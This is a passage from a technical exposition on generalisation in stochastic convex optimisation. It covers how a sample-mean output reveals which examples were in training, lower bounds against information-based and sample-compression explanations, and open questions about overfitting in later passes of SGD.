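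This leaves a trace of every training example in the output. Suppose the signs are fair coin tosses and the output is the sample mean z̄. Its inner product is about 1/n with a training example and about 0 with a fresh one, and both have a standard deviation of about 1/√(nd). For n = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000, the difference is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.00003, so we can recognise the training examples almost perfectly. Attias and colleagues prove that for every algorithm with the optimal sample size, there is a distribution on which an observer can identify a constant fraction of the training sample while rarely mistaking a fresh example for a training example.

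They also rule out sample compression, a related explanation in which an algorithm generalises because a few of the examples determine its output. Support vector machines have this property, but in SCO, an algorithm with the optimal sample size can need a number of examples proportional to n to determine its output.

The loss in these proofs is linear, so uniform convergence holds and every algorithm that stays in the unit ball has an expected generalisation gap of at most order 1/√n. The information bound is constant only because it is loose. The result rules out the claim that accurate algorithms generalise because their outputs contain little information about the sample, but it does not show that containing a lot of information harms generalisation.

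One refinement of the bound uses only the difference between the output's losses on the two candidates in each pair, but this does not fix the bound. *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) proves that these differences still reveal order n bits in the worst case when the sample size is optimal and d is at least proportional to n. The theorem covers logistic regression. The differences are typically only of order ε, but the standard bound multiplies the information by the full range of the loss. Using their typical size instead gives the right order on average over the distributions in the proof, but that size already bounds the gap without using the information.

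### Open questions about later passes

It is still unclear how the worst-case excess risk grows during the second pass. The freshness argument covers only the first n steps, and the lower bound applies only from step 2n. If the algorithm returns the average of all its points, m extra steps move this average by at most 2m/n. The excess risk is then at most 1/√n + 2m/n, so it stays of order 1/√n for √n extra steps. The current point can deteriorate sooner. In the two-pass construction, it reaches its bad position before the middle of the second pass.

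For smooth losses, the stability bound at the usual step size becomes useless after about √n passes. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open what the true risk is in this case. Their construction uses kinks in the loss to hold the run at the origin and then steer it, so they expect smooth losses to need different techniques.

They also ask whether later passes can similarly increase the population risk when uniform convergence holds, as it does for linear predictions on the unit ball. In that case the gap between training loss and population risk is small at every point, so a high population risk would have to come with a high training loss. The problem would then be a failure to minimise the training loss rather than overfitting.
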